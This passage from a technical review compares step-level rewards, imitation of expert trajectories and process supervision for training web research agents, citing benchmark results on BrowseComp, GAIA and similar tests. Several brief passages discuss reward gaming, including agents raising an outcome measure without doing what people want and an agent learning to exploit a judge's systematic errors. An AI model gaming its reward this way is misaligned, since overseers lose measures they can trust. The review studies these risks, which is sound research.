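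## Tests on web tasks that take dozens of steps

Step rewards should help more on longer tasks, because a single outcome reward contains much less information about each of forty searches than about each of two. Most experiments on step rewards use questions that need only a few searches, but several teams have trained agents on web research that takes dozens of steps. Step rewards usually helped on these longer tasks too, but they added only one or two percentage points on the hardest test. The evidence that their benefit grows with task length is mixed.

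### BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find. Each question describes its answer indirectly, through several conditions. *Beyond Outcome Rewards: Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents* (Haoze Wu, Chuqiao Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. The question asks who leads a volunteer weather-observing program at a forecast office whose region is known for a city with an artwork made of half-buried cars. The agent has to work out that the artwork is Cadillac Ranch in Amarillo, Texas, identify the program and find the right staff page. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, and xbench-DeepSearch has 100 research questions.

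OpenAI's first deep research agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp in 2025. The highest score listed in *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, August 2026) was 83.4%, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. Stronger models have come out since, so the record is probably higher now. Controlled comparisons of rewards use much smaller models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, which mostly score below 21%.

### SSPO: smaller penalties for good steps in failed attempts

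Failed attempts on such questions tend to be long. When Wu, Kuang and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter model to generate example attempts, the correct ones averaged 20.5 tool calls and the incorrect ones 65.5.

SSPO adjusts the penalty that GRPO gives each step of a failed attempt. A language model with access to the answer first collects about five short pieces of supporting evidence for each training question. After a failed attempt, a copy of the agent reads this evidence along with the agent's wrong answer. The trainer then compares how probable each step is for the copy and for the agent itself. A step that is twice as probable for the copy gets half the penalty, while one that is less probable for the copy gets a penalty up to 20% larger. Successful attempts keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

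The agent shouldn't simply imitate the informed copy, because the copy hardly needs to search. On 50 sample questions, the model answered 46% correctly and took 17.7 turns on average. The informed copy, which had the evidence in its prompt, answered 82% correctly and took 3.5 turns. An agent trained to imitate the copy searched less and scored 11.8% on a subset of BrowseComp, compared with 12.8% for GRPO. SSPO scored 14.5%, but a version of it that weighted single tokens instead of whole steps scored 11.8%.

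The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on three full tests. FRAMES, from Google, tests factual accuracy and reasoning.

| Test | Average turns with GRPO | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 38.0 | 11.7% | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| GAIA | 14.5 | 44.8% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| FRAMES | 7.6 | 67.2% | 69.8% | 73.0% |

SSPO roughly doubled the gain from reinforcement learning on each test. After 100 training steps, it matched or beat GRPO after 200, and the extra scoring took about 5% of the training time. SSPO needs a strong model to collect the evidence beforehand. When the copy saw only the wrong answer, without that evidence, the agent did slightly worse than with GRPO.

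### STAMP and EG-GRPO: credit for finding evidence first

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the training questions in *STAMP* from a graph of facts, so they knew which people, places and relations an agent had to find. The agent cites web pages in its answer. GPT-5.1 checks which of the needed facts each cited page supports, and a program traces the page back to the step where its address first appeared. Among the attempts they analyzed, 83.5% of the steps in those with correct answers found no needed evidence, while 7.0% of the steps in those with wrong answers found some.

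Each supported fact gives its step a credit of 0.03, up to 0.10 per step. STAMP raises a positive advantage or shrinks a negative one toward zero by this proportion. In the film example, suppose C cites the film's article, which identifies the director and confirms who directed the film. C's first search then gets an advantage of about −0.94 instead of −1, while D's searches stay at −1.

Xu and colleagues tested this small adjustment on a 30-billion-parameter model. They report higher accuracy than with GRPO: 20.9% versus 18.9% on BrowseComp, 36.3% versus 30.8% on BrowseComp-ZH, and 73% versus 70% on xbench-DeepSearch.

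Tests of other settings make these gains look less certain. With a credit of zero per fact, STAMP would be identical to GRPO, so a credit of 0.01 should score between GRPO and the full method. It scored 17.8% on BrowseComp and 29.4% on BrowseComp-ZH, below both. Removing the per-step limit lowered the BrowseComp score to 16.3%, and checking evidence by matching words instead of using GPT-5.1 lowered it to 15.6%. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings, or training runs can differ by a few points by chance.

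*EG-GRPO* also credits the step that first found each needed fact, but it adds this credit to the GRPO advantage instead of rescaling the advantage. A step's score is the share of the needed facts that it was the first to find, plus a discounted share for facts found later in the attempt. The method compares this score with the scores of steps in other attempts that had already found the same facts. If there are too few of these, it compares the score with those of steps that had found the same number of facts, or, failing that, with those of all steps for the same question. It then adds half of the resulting step advantage to the attempt's ordinary advantage.

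The same study retrained several other methods, including C-GRPO, which rewards a whole attempt for its answer and the evidence it cites but gives no credit for particular steps. The five tests are BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and two versions of xbench-DeepSearch.

| Method | 4B, BrowseComp | 4B, average of five tests | 30B, BrowseComp | 30B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.7% | 27.3% | 10.3% | 30.6% |
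| GiGPO | 7.0% | 24.8% | 10.5% | 31.2% |
| C-GRPO | 7.0% | 28.6% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| STAMP | 7.3% | 28.2% | 10.8% | 32.7% |
| EG-GRPO | 8.0% | 32.3% | 11.1% | 34.3% |

EG-GRPO had the best average with both models. Its largest gains over GRPO were 11.1 points on GAIA with the 4B model and 6.6 points on one version of xbench-DeepSearch with the 30B model. Its gains on BrowseComp were much smaller. STAMP gained only half a point on BrowseComp with the 30B model, a quarter of the gain its developers had found. C-GRPO did about as well as STAMP, so rewarding whole attempts for good evidence may capture much of the benefit of crediting individual steps.

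The two studies started from the same 30B model, but plain GRPO scored 18.9% on BrowseComp in one and 10.3% in the other. This 8.6-point gap is about four times the largest BrowseComp gain from step credit in either study. The studies used different example attempts, training questions and judge models.

EG-GRPO seems to change how the agent searches. During training, the 4B agent's tool calls fell sharply under GRPO and more slowly under EG-GRPO, and only the EG-GRPO agent steadily found more of the needed facts. But the list of needed facts can be misleading, because an agent may not need all of them. In a sample of attempts from before this training, the correct attempts found a median of 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for the incorrect ones. One question asks which journal published a writer's article on African literature with "polyphony" in its title, and adds clues about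 a concert tour and a film about a US president. An agent could answer efficiently by searching for the article directly, but it would earn credit for at most three of the seven listed facts.

### ICA: credit for pages that successful attempts found

Without a list of facts, a trainer can also estimate which pages were useful. *ICA* (Pang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rate of attempts that found a page with that of attempts that didn't. A search or page visit earns a reward of 1 if it turned up any of the pages with the largest positive differences, and 0 otherwise. The final answer earns a separate reward.

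In the film example, two of the three attempts that found the film's article succeeded, and D, which didn't find it, failed, so the article's score is 2/3. One of the two attempts that found the director's article succeeded, and so did one of the two that didn't find it, so that article scores zero. A's second search gets no reward because B happened to guess correctly.

An 8-billion-parameter model that reads web pages as images scored 69.9% on GAIA after training with ICA, 60.2% after outcome-only training, and 56.4% before reinforcement learning. The test has only 103 questions, so the gap between the two training methods is ten questions.

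ICA also changes the reward for the answer, which makes it harder to tell what the step credit contributed. The agent loses nearly a full point for a wrong answer if it answers almost immediately, half a point if it has used a quarter of the available context, and nothing if it has used all of it. This discourages the agent from answering too early, which could improve its accuracy even without credit for useful pages.

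### Whether the benefit grows with length

On BrowseComp, step credit beat outcome-only training in all six comparisons from SSPO, STAMP, EG-GRPO and TRACE (the method that Tao and colleagues tested with up to 60 tool calls). The gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.1 points. Any one of them could be due to chance, but it probably isn't chance that all six favor step credit, although teams are less likely to publish methods that lose. The gains are no larger, in points, than many of those on short questions.

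SSPO's results allow a comparison between tests with shorter and longer attempts within one study, but which gained more depends on the measure. In percentage points, SSPO gained most on FRAMES, which had the shortest attempts. In relative terms, it gained most on BrowseComp, where the number of right answers rose by 15%, compared with 4% to 5% on the other two tests. The tests also differ in difficulty, so neither measure isolates the effect of length.

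Pang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that identifying useful steps matters more in long attempts. They had a model answer questions using only a tenth of the pages and search results from an attempt. For attempts of under 20 steps, the model was 69% accurate with the items ICA ranked highest and 67% accurate with randomly chosen ones. For attempts of 80 to 99 steps, it was 75% and 46% accurate, respectively. However, the longest group seems to contain only 24 attempts, and the gap didn't widen steadily in between. The experiment tests how well ICA identifies useful evidence, not whether training on its scores helps more on long tasks.

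*AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a copy of the agent written advice on how to do simulated household tasks. After each step, the trainer updates an estimate of the attempt's chance of success, based on how much the advice raises or lowers the probability of the agent's action. In a successful attempt, steps that raise the estimate get more of the credit.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the GRPO agent's success rate fell by 2.9 points for each extra turn a type of task required, while AgentOPSD's fell by 0.5. These estimates come from only six types of task. Both agents did equally well on the simplest type, moving one object, but AgentOPSD succeeded on 84.2% of tasks with two objects, compared with 57.9% for GRPO. *ERA* (2025), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, similarly reports that more frequent rewards helped much more on long tasks than on short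 ones, where the gain was 2.1%.

AgentOPSD's search tests last only about four turns, so they provide little evidence about longer tasks. The 3B model's average over seven question sets rose from 36.4% with GRPO to about 46% with AgentOPSD, but most of this gain came from Bamboogle, where its score rose from 26.4% to 68.1%. The untrained model had already scored 59.7% on Bamboogle, so the GRPO score may reflect a problem with training or scoring. On the other six sets, the average gain was 3.9 points for the 3B model and 2.5 for the 7B model.

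Several of these methods also can't help when every attempt in a group fails, which happens often on hard questions. SSPO, STAMP and AgentOPSD only rescale the GRPO advantage, which is zero when all the rewards are equal. ICA also gives searches no credit in such groups. EG-GRPO can still reward a useful search when every attempt fails, but its BrowseComp gains were among the smallest, so this limitation probably isn't the only reason the gains are modest.

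### What the developers of research agents reward

Companies often disclose little about how they train their research agents. Pang and colleagues point out that the optimization methods behind OpenAI's deep research agent and xAI's Grok 3 remain largely secret. Developers of more open systems describe a range of training choices.

*AREX* (2026) describes a research agent rewarded mainly for a correct final answer. Its developers add a small reward for steps they consider decisive and adjust the training so that attempts with many steps don't dominate the updates. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) instead describes using PPO to assign credit to individual tokens. Its developers chose PPO partly because writing a research report involves many steps and sources.

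*Long-MDR* (2026) handles long tasks differently. It trains an agent to work with both text and images for 75 or more tool turns. The agent first learns from a teacher model's feedback on the agent's own attempts. The developers then gradually raise the limit on turns, and intervene if the agent stops trying different approaches. None of these three measures rewards individual searches.

Outcome rewards can be enough to produce a strong agent. Lu and colleagues list Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent with about 30 billion parameters, among systems trained mainly with rewards for whole attempts. It scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, more than twice what STAMP scored with a model of similar size. But this result alone can't show whether step rewards would have raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score further.

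Lu and colleagues trained their own agent, ABSeeker, which relies on step scores throughout. A language model starts from the known answer and searches the web for the clues that lead to it. It then scores every step of an attempt from 0 to 2. A step starts at 1, gains 0.8 for each clue it finds or confirms, and loses 0.8 for each correct clue it dismisses. In one failed attempt at a question about the skincare brand CeraVe, step 22 scored 1.8 for connecting the brand to a key ingredient. Step 56 scored 0.2 because the agent abandoned good evidence for CeraVe and went back to a wrong candidate.

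As with IGPO, normalizing the scores within each group could reward useless steps, in this case whenever mistakes pull the average below 1.

ABSeeker, a 4-billion-parameter agent, scored 37.3% on BrowseComp with up to 200 tool calls per question. It did better than other agents of its size, but they had different training data and in some cases different starting models, so the lead can't be attributed to step scores alone. Managing what stays in the agent's context during a long search raised its score to 55.3%. This 18-point gain required no change to the reward and is far larger than any gain from step credit in the controlled BrowseComp comparisons.

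## Imitating expert browsing compared with reinforcement on final answers

Before any reinforcement learning, several of the agents in the BrowseComp comparisons learned to copy browsing trajectories generated by a stronger model, much as WebGPT learned to copy human demonstrations. Developers call this stage imitation, supervised fine-tuning or a cold start. It can improve an agent's accuracy more than the reinforcement learning that follows.

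### What copying can and can't teach

Imitation raises the probability of every token that the recorded agent wrote. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, train their agent to minimize

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_N)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the reasoning, queries and answer, and each p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. A mask excludes the search results, as in Search-R1's training.

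Imitation provides a training signal for every token, whereas an outcome reward provides one number for a whole attempt. Imitation is therefore good at teaching behavior that a model would rarely find by chance, such as formatting a tool call, planning for a long question or rewording failed queries. In *KnowGPO* (2026), for example, an 8-billion-parameter model formatted more than 98.5% of its tool calls correctly after imitating about 8,100 trajectories.

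But imitation treats all copied tokens as equally good. Most developers keep only trajectories that end in a right answer, which are A and B in the running example. The agent then learns B's guess as thoroughly as A's second search. It learns nothing from D, because imitation has no negative advantages to discourage a repeated query.

Small departures from the recorded path can also add up. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of straying into an unfamiliar situation and can't find its way back. It would stay on course in 92% of four-step attempts but only 45% of 40-step attempts. The recorded trajectories include some of the stronger model's wrong turns and recoveries, but the agent will make different mistakes.

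Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model for ten passes on 69 correct trajectories from GAIA, then tested it on the same set. It scored only 37.4%. They think this is partly because the live web keeps changing, so the agent can't simply replay what it memorized.

Filtering can make the copied trajectories better than the stronger model's average attempt, but it can't supply examples for questions that model never solves. Trajectories are also expensive to collect. *SAGE* points out that imitation needs complete trajectories, while an outcome reward needs only questions and answers.

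### Four recipes for making trajectories

WebDancer, WebSailor, DeepDive and QUEST all began with writing harder questions, because existing training sets rarely require long searches. For WebDancer, GPT-4o wrote 60,000 questions from linked web pages. Another 40,000 started as simple questions in which a model replaced a name with a description it had found by searching. Each replacement adds a step without changing the answer.

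*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) starts from an obscure person, place or thing and follows links between web pages to build a graph of related facts. A model turns part of the graph into a question and makes the details vaguer, so an exact date might become "in the early 2010s". *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) generates questions in a similar way from existing databases of facts, and discards those that GPT-4o with a search tool answers correctly in at least one of four attempts.

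*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers research reports as well as short answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses the web, starting from trending search terms, and writes tasks, each with a list of requirements for the answer. The team used about 8,000 of these tasks.

In each recipe, a stronger model then attempts the questions, often several times, and the developers keep the attempts that pass their checks.

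| Recipe | Source of trajectories | Main requirements | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | GPT-4o (short reasoning) and QwQ-Plus (long reasoning) | Valid format, right answer, little repetition, approval by a judge model | 7,678 short and 6,550 long |
| WebSailor | Open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B | Right answer, at most 32,000 tokens, more than five tool calls | Just over 2,000 |
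| DeepDive | Claude Sonnet 4 | Selection from several attempts | 858 |
| QUEST | Tongyi DeepResearch | Full marks on checkable tasks, nearly as good as a reference answer on reports | 23,920 |

The source's writing style matters because the agent copies it too. When Wu and colleagues used the long-reasoning trajectories instead of the short ones, invalid outputs rose from 0.65% to 21.4% in one model, often because it repeated itself until it ran out of context. Li and colleagues avoid this by discarding the original reasoning and having another model write a short justification for each action. That model sees what the action returned before it writes, so the agent learns from reasons made up afterwards, which could make its own reasoning less faithful.

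QUEST has a similar weakness. When Tongyi DeepResearch fails a checkable task, it tries again using the detailed grading of its failed attempt as a hint. This produces trajectories for harder tasks, but some choices in them may make sense only to a model that has seen the hint.

Synthetic questions can also be faulty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't always have a unique answer, so an outcome reward will sometimes penalize an agent for giving a valid answer. One of their two printed examples asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital and gives the answer "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. That may be a slip in the paper, but the same mistake in the training data would reward the wrong answer.

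### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

All four teams trained their agents first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that scores whole attempts. WebDancer and WebSailor give 90% of the reward for the answer and 10% for the format. DeepDive gives 1 for a right answer in a correctly formatted attempt and subtracts up to 0.1 if the agent's queries resemble one another. QUEST rewards the share of requirements met, with extra credit for citations that support their claims.

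DeepDive's results most clearly separate the effects of imitating expert browsing from those of reinforcement on final answers. All the models in the table could browse. SEAL-0 tests whether an agent can choose between differing search results.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | SEAL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before training | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 9B, after imitation | 5.6% | 15.7% | 35.0% | 15.2% |
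| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 6.3% | 15.1% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| 32B, before training | 1.3% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| 32B, after imitation | 9.5% | 23.0% | 48.5% | 23.9% |
| 32B, after reinforcement learning | 15.3% | 29.7% | 51.8% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (source of trajectories) | 14.7% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 37.8% |

Imitating 858 trajectories raised scores more than reinforcement learning did on all four tests, at both model sizes. Reinforcement learning still improved the 32B model on every test, and the 5.8-point gain on BrowseComp is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions. With the 9B model, it raised two scores and lowered two. Lu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may reason less well or may have overfitted to the synthetic questions.

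The finished 32B agent roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4 on three tests but remained far behind on SEAL-0. Its 0.6-point lead on BrowseComp could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning makes an agent better than the model it learned from.

QUEST provides stronger evidence, but its results are harder to interpret. Its main 35B agent beat Tongyi DeepResearch on all eight tests, but started from a newer model. When Xie and colleagues used the same starting model as Tongyi DeepResearch, their agent won on five tests and lost on three. It scored 28.6% to Tongyi DeepResearch's 16.7% on Mind2Web 2, which requires cited answers, but 37.0% to 43.4% on BrowseComp. The agent also had other models to learn from, since GPT-5.2 polished the example reports and GPT-5-mini added citations.

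For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues set aside 864 checkable tasks that Tongyi DeepResearch had never completed. It left no successful attempts at these tasks to imitate, but partial credit for each requirement met can still reward improvement. They found that imitation raised most scores on checkable tasks but lowered the quality of reports. Reinforcement learning then improved the reports substantially, but slightly lowered scores on GAIA and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Imitation also made the agent rigid, so on BrowseComp-Plus, which allows only a search tool, it kept trying to call the other tools it had seen in the trajectories.

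WebDancer and WebSailor suggest that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from agents doing reliably what they could already do sometimes. Both compare Pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, with Pass@3, the share of questions that an agent gets right at least once in three attempts. For WebDancer's agents built on ordinary instruction-following models, Pass@1 after reinforcement learning was about as high as Pass@3 had been after imitation. WebSailor's Pass@1 also rose proportionally more than its Pass@3. WebDancer's agent built on the reasoning model QwQ-32B gained little in accuracy, although its answers became more consistent.

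Much of this inconsistency remains after reinforcement learning. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, DeepDive's finished agent answered 12.0% correctly in one attempt but 37.6% at least once in eight. Choosing the answer that took the fewest tool calls raised its score to 24.8% with no further training. As with WebGPT, selecting among attempts improved the score more than reinforcement learning did, which had raised it from 7.5% to 12.0% on this sample.

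### Reinforcement learning without imitation

Search-R1 learned without trajectories to copy, but its questions were short enough for an untrained model to answer some of them. On harder questions, the first successes may be too rare to learn from. Before training, DeepDive's 32B model answered 1.3% of BrowseComp questions correctly. At that rate, at least 81% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no right answer. Imitation raised its accuracy to 9.5%, which lowers this minimum to 20% and gives GRPO many more groups to learn from.

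*KnowGPO* goes further and chooses questions to suit the imitation-trained agent, keeping 649 that the agent answers correctly in 40% to 60% of attempts. At those success rates, fewer than one in a thousand groups of 16 attempts would be all correct or all wrong.

Li and colleagues trained a 32B model with and without a cold start. The model without one improved more during reinforcement learning but finished with lower scores, and the gap was widest on BrowseComp. It also made far fewer tool calls throughout. The runs lasted only 50 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

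Wu and colleagues report a more severe failure. QwQ-32B trained by reinforcement learning alone reached a Pass@3 of only 5% on GAIA, though the same model had scored 37.8% in single attempts before training. Rare successes can't explain such a large drop, so a difference in the required format or an unstable run seems more likely.

### SWiRL: sound steps or right answers

Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, tested whether a trajectory needs a right answer to be worth learning from. They had Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model, make five attempts at each of 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with at most five steps per attempt. They then compared four ways of choosing the training data, using the same number of trajectories each time:

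- no filter
- trajectories in which a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge found every step reasonable
- trajectories with the right answer
- trajectories that passed both checks

Their training method, SWiRL, cuts each trajectory into one exercise per step. An exercise contains the question and everything that happened before that step. Gemma writes its own next query or answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores it, and training maximizes the average score:

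J = average of R(a | s), over recorded situations s and the model's own actions a

The scoring uses no reference answers. It also requires no new searches, which makes training fast, but Gemma never receives the results its new queries would have returned.

Training on trajectories with approved steps gave the best results. Keeping only trajectories with a right answer did worse than using no filter, except on MuSiQue. Goldie and colleagues suggest that SWiRL benefits from training on both good and bad examples.

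The formula points to a simpler explanation. The recorded final answer comes after the last situation, so it never appears in an exercise. Suppose attempt C is in the training data. Ordinary imitation would teach Gemma to copy C's misreading. SWiRL instead gives Gemma the question and both articles, lets it write its own answer, and scores that answer. The misreading therefore has no effect, and C's two good searches still give Gemma useful practice in reading the director's article.

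Filtering by answer also changes the mix of questions. If Gemma gets one question right in all five attempts and another in only one, the easy question ends up with five times as many trajectories. Questions it always gets wrong disappear, even if it searched sensibly and the reference answer was faulty. Lucky guesses like B also pass the filter. Goldie and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

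The table gives Gemma's accuracy before and after SWiRL training on HotpotQA, as graded by judge models. The 95% margins of error are about 2 to 3 points.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| MuSiQue | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| CofCA (questions about an altered Wikipedia) | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| BeerQA (some questions need more hops) | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, with a calculator) | 68.5% | 76.5% |

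The gain in mathematics suggests that the model learned something more general from SWiRL than how to search Wikipedia. Training on mathematics also helped with search, raising HotpotQA accuracy from 65% to 71% in a separate test. But the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma improved less consistently outside HotpotQA.

In the same study, training Gemma to imitate the trajectories made it less accurate. Its accuracy fell less when the trajectories had both sound steps and right answers, as one would expect if the model copies whatever answers are in its training data. When Goldie and colleagues used trajectories written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemma's accuracy fell even further, perhaps because Gemini's writing style is so different from Gemma's.

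This is consistent with DeepDive's large gains from imitation, because Gemma could already search and answer most HotpotQA questions, so it had little to learn from copying its own attempts. DeepDive's 32B model, by contrast, averaged only 1.5 tool calls on BrowseComp questions before training and 32.7 after imitation. SWiRL also had an advantage over imitation because Gemini scored every new action. The study shows that right answers are a poor filter for this method, but it doesn't show how the method compares with an outcome reward, because no version of SWiRL was trained on one.

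### How much depends on the data

In DeepDive, Lu and colleagues tested how much the training questions matter by replacing their synthetic questions with HotpotQA in each stage. Accuracy fell on all four tests both times. On the BrowseComp sample, imitation reached 4.9% with HotpotQA trajectories and 7.5% with synthetic ones. Starting from the better of these two models, reinforcement learning reached 9.2% with HotpotQA questions and 12.0% with synthetic ones.

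They also had people write about 3,300 questions in the style of BrowseComp, with help from OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then raised the 32B agent's BrowseComp score from 11.4% to 22.2%, nearly twice the gain it had produced with the original questions. On SEAL-0, which tests a different skill, the score rose only from 22.5% to 23.0%. The benefit of reinforcement learning on final answers seems to depend heavily on how closely the training questions resemble the test.

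Comparing WebDancer with WebSailor also suggests that training data can matter more than the training method. Both trained Qwen2.5 32B by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with almost the same reward. WebSailor scored 10.5% on BrowseComp and WebDancer 2.5%, although WebSailor imitated fewer than a third as many trajectories. WebSailor's training questions were much harder: DeepSeek-R1 with browsing tools answered 38.9% of them before filtering, compared with 84.4% of WebDancer's. The reasoning style and the algorithm also differed, so harder questions may not account for the whole gap. But Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a better document collection could matter more than the choice of training method.

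Imitation can also carry over to new kinds of question. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate 1,132 responses from GPT-5.5, all to training questions for a single test, SEC. Its recall rose by 8.6 points on SEC, 13.2 on a test of web questions and 1.2 on LongSeal. The model beat Harness-1, an agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, on every measure reported. But the two agents had different training data and software around the model, so the result doesn't establish that imitation alone is better.

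Imitation and reinforcement learning are hard to compare even within one training recipe, because they use different amounts of data. DeepDive's agent imitated 858 trajectories, while a single pass through its 2,234 reinforcement-learning questions takes 35,744 attempts. ReasonRAG came closer to a fair comparison. Imitation slightly beat training with an outcome reward when both used the same number of questions, but fell well behind when the outcome-reward training had twice as many. The two methods still used different amounts of computation.

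*PrimeSeeker* (2026) isolates the choice of reward by starting two agents from the same imitation-trained model and giving them the same questions. A comparable test of reinforcement learning itself would collect the agent's own attempts, train one copy to imitate the correct ones, and train another on all of them with positive and negative advantages. DeepDive lacks that control. Its results support using both stages, but some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may come from more practice on better questions.

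## Rewarding sound research method when conclusions cannot be checked

Nearly all the rewards in the earlier experiments depend on a known answer or a pass-or-fail test. Even PPR, whose judge scores searches without the reference answer, adds the outcome to every step score. But people also want AI agents to research questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how a policy will turn out over the next twenty years. For these questions, a trainer could reward sound research methods instead, if a person or a model can recognize them.

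### The argument for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for rewarding sound method when conclusions cannot be checked. They worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They point out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

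Their example of research is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The researcher clarifies the question and searches for papers, then checks whether each paper addresses the question, studied similar people, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a low risk of bias. The researcher discards the papers that fail and summarizes the rest, or relaxes the question if none remain. A trainer can give feedback on each step without knowing whether the supplements work.

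As an argument about training research agents, this rests on four premises:

1. Some conclusions can't be checked in time to train on them.
2. People or models can judge single steps more reliably than they can judge the conclusion.
3. Sound steps make a true conclusion more likely.
4. Step scores continue to measure soundness once an agent trains on them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a capable enough system trained on outcomes will eventually find ways to raise the outcome measure without doing what people want. This argument favors step scores only if they are harder to game than outcome measures.

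### Conclusions that come too late

Some research lacks usable outcome data. Stuhlmüller and Byun give forecasts several decades ahead, policy decisions and AI alignment research as examples. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul makes a similar distinction within AI safety research. Some tasks produce a number that anyone can check, such as how well a model resists attempts to make it break its rules. It is much harder to check whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

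Training agents on questions with short, checkable answers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will write good long reports. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents trained mainly on short answers, using four sets of questions that call for long reports. Search-R1 averaged 14.9 and Tongyi DeepResearch 50.0, compared with 36.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model with simple retrieval. These agents are at a disadvantage on the tests, partly because one of the four gives credit for citations and the agents don't provide any.

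### Whether anyone can judge a single step

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well people and models judge which research proposals to pursue, an early step in research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

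The experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, they preferred the same proposal in 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues built the final test from such judgments, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the resulting 92 labels 77% of the time.

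The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst with about 41%. Only Fable 5 beat chance by more than the margin of error. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors were systematic, which is worse for training than random error because an agent can learn to exploit them. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, but the models did so anyway. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it got only about four of the 18 right. An agent trained on such a judge's scores might learn to echo the question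 instead of improving its plan.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. *TASTE* also tests an unusually hard kind of step. It is much easier to judge whether a paper describes a randomized trial, and the judges of search steps in VERITAS and CW-GRPO agreed with about nine in ten human labels. So the premise that steps are easier to judge than conclusions seems to hold for narrow checks, but not yet for judging which research is promising.

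*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models plan experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate, fixed coding agent carried them out. A model that matched an expert's score with half the computation counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. However, these problems produce a score at the end, so the study doesn't show that a judge could have recognized the good designs beforehand.

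Political science shows a similar division between designing a study and choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026) assessed the two separately in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*. The newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. A trainer might therefore start by rewarding study design and leave the choice of question to people.

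### Whether sound steps lead to true conclusions

Suppose a literature review has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the whole review is right 60% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% brings this to 90%. Improving each step therefore matters more as research gets longer, provided the steps cover everything that could go wrong.

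A review can pass every check on its method and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a review of iron trials could accurately summarize well-run studies but be misleading because trials that found no benefit were never published. For a related reason, GopherCite gave some answers that were false even though the quotes it cited supported them.

Shao and colleagues graded method and results separately on 47 questions about gene variants that cause disease. One score measured how many expert-identified facts a report contained. Others measured whether its sources supported its claims, whether it had the right type of evidence, and whether it related its sources to one another. The agents built on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive on the measures of evidence. Evidently, an agent can handle sources well and still give an incomplete answer,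 though the comparison involves few questions and very different models.

### Rubrics that change during training

Even an accurate score may stop measuring soundness once an agent trains on it, as the filler steps in mathematics showed. DR Tulu addresses this by changing the criteria as the agent learns. It scores reports with a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights:

score = (sum of weight × judge's rating, over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

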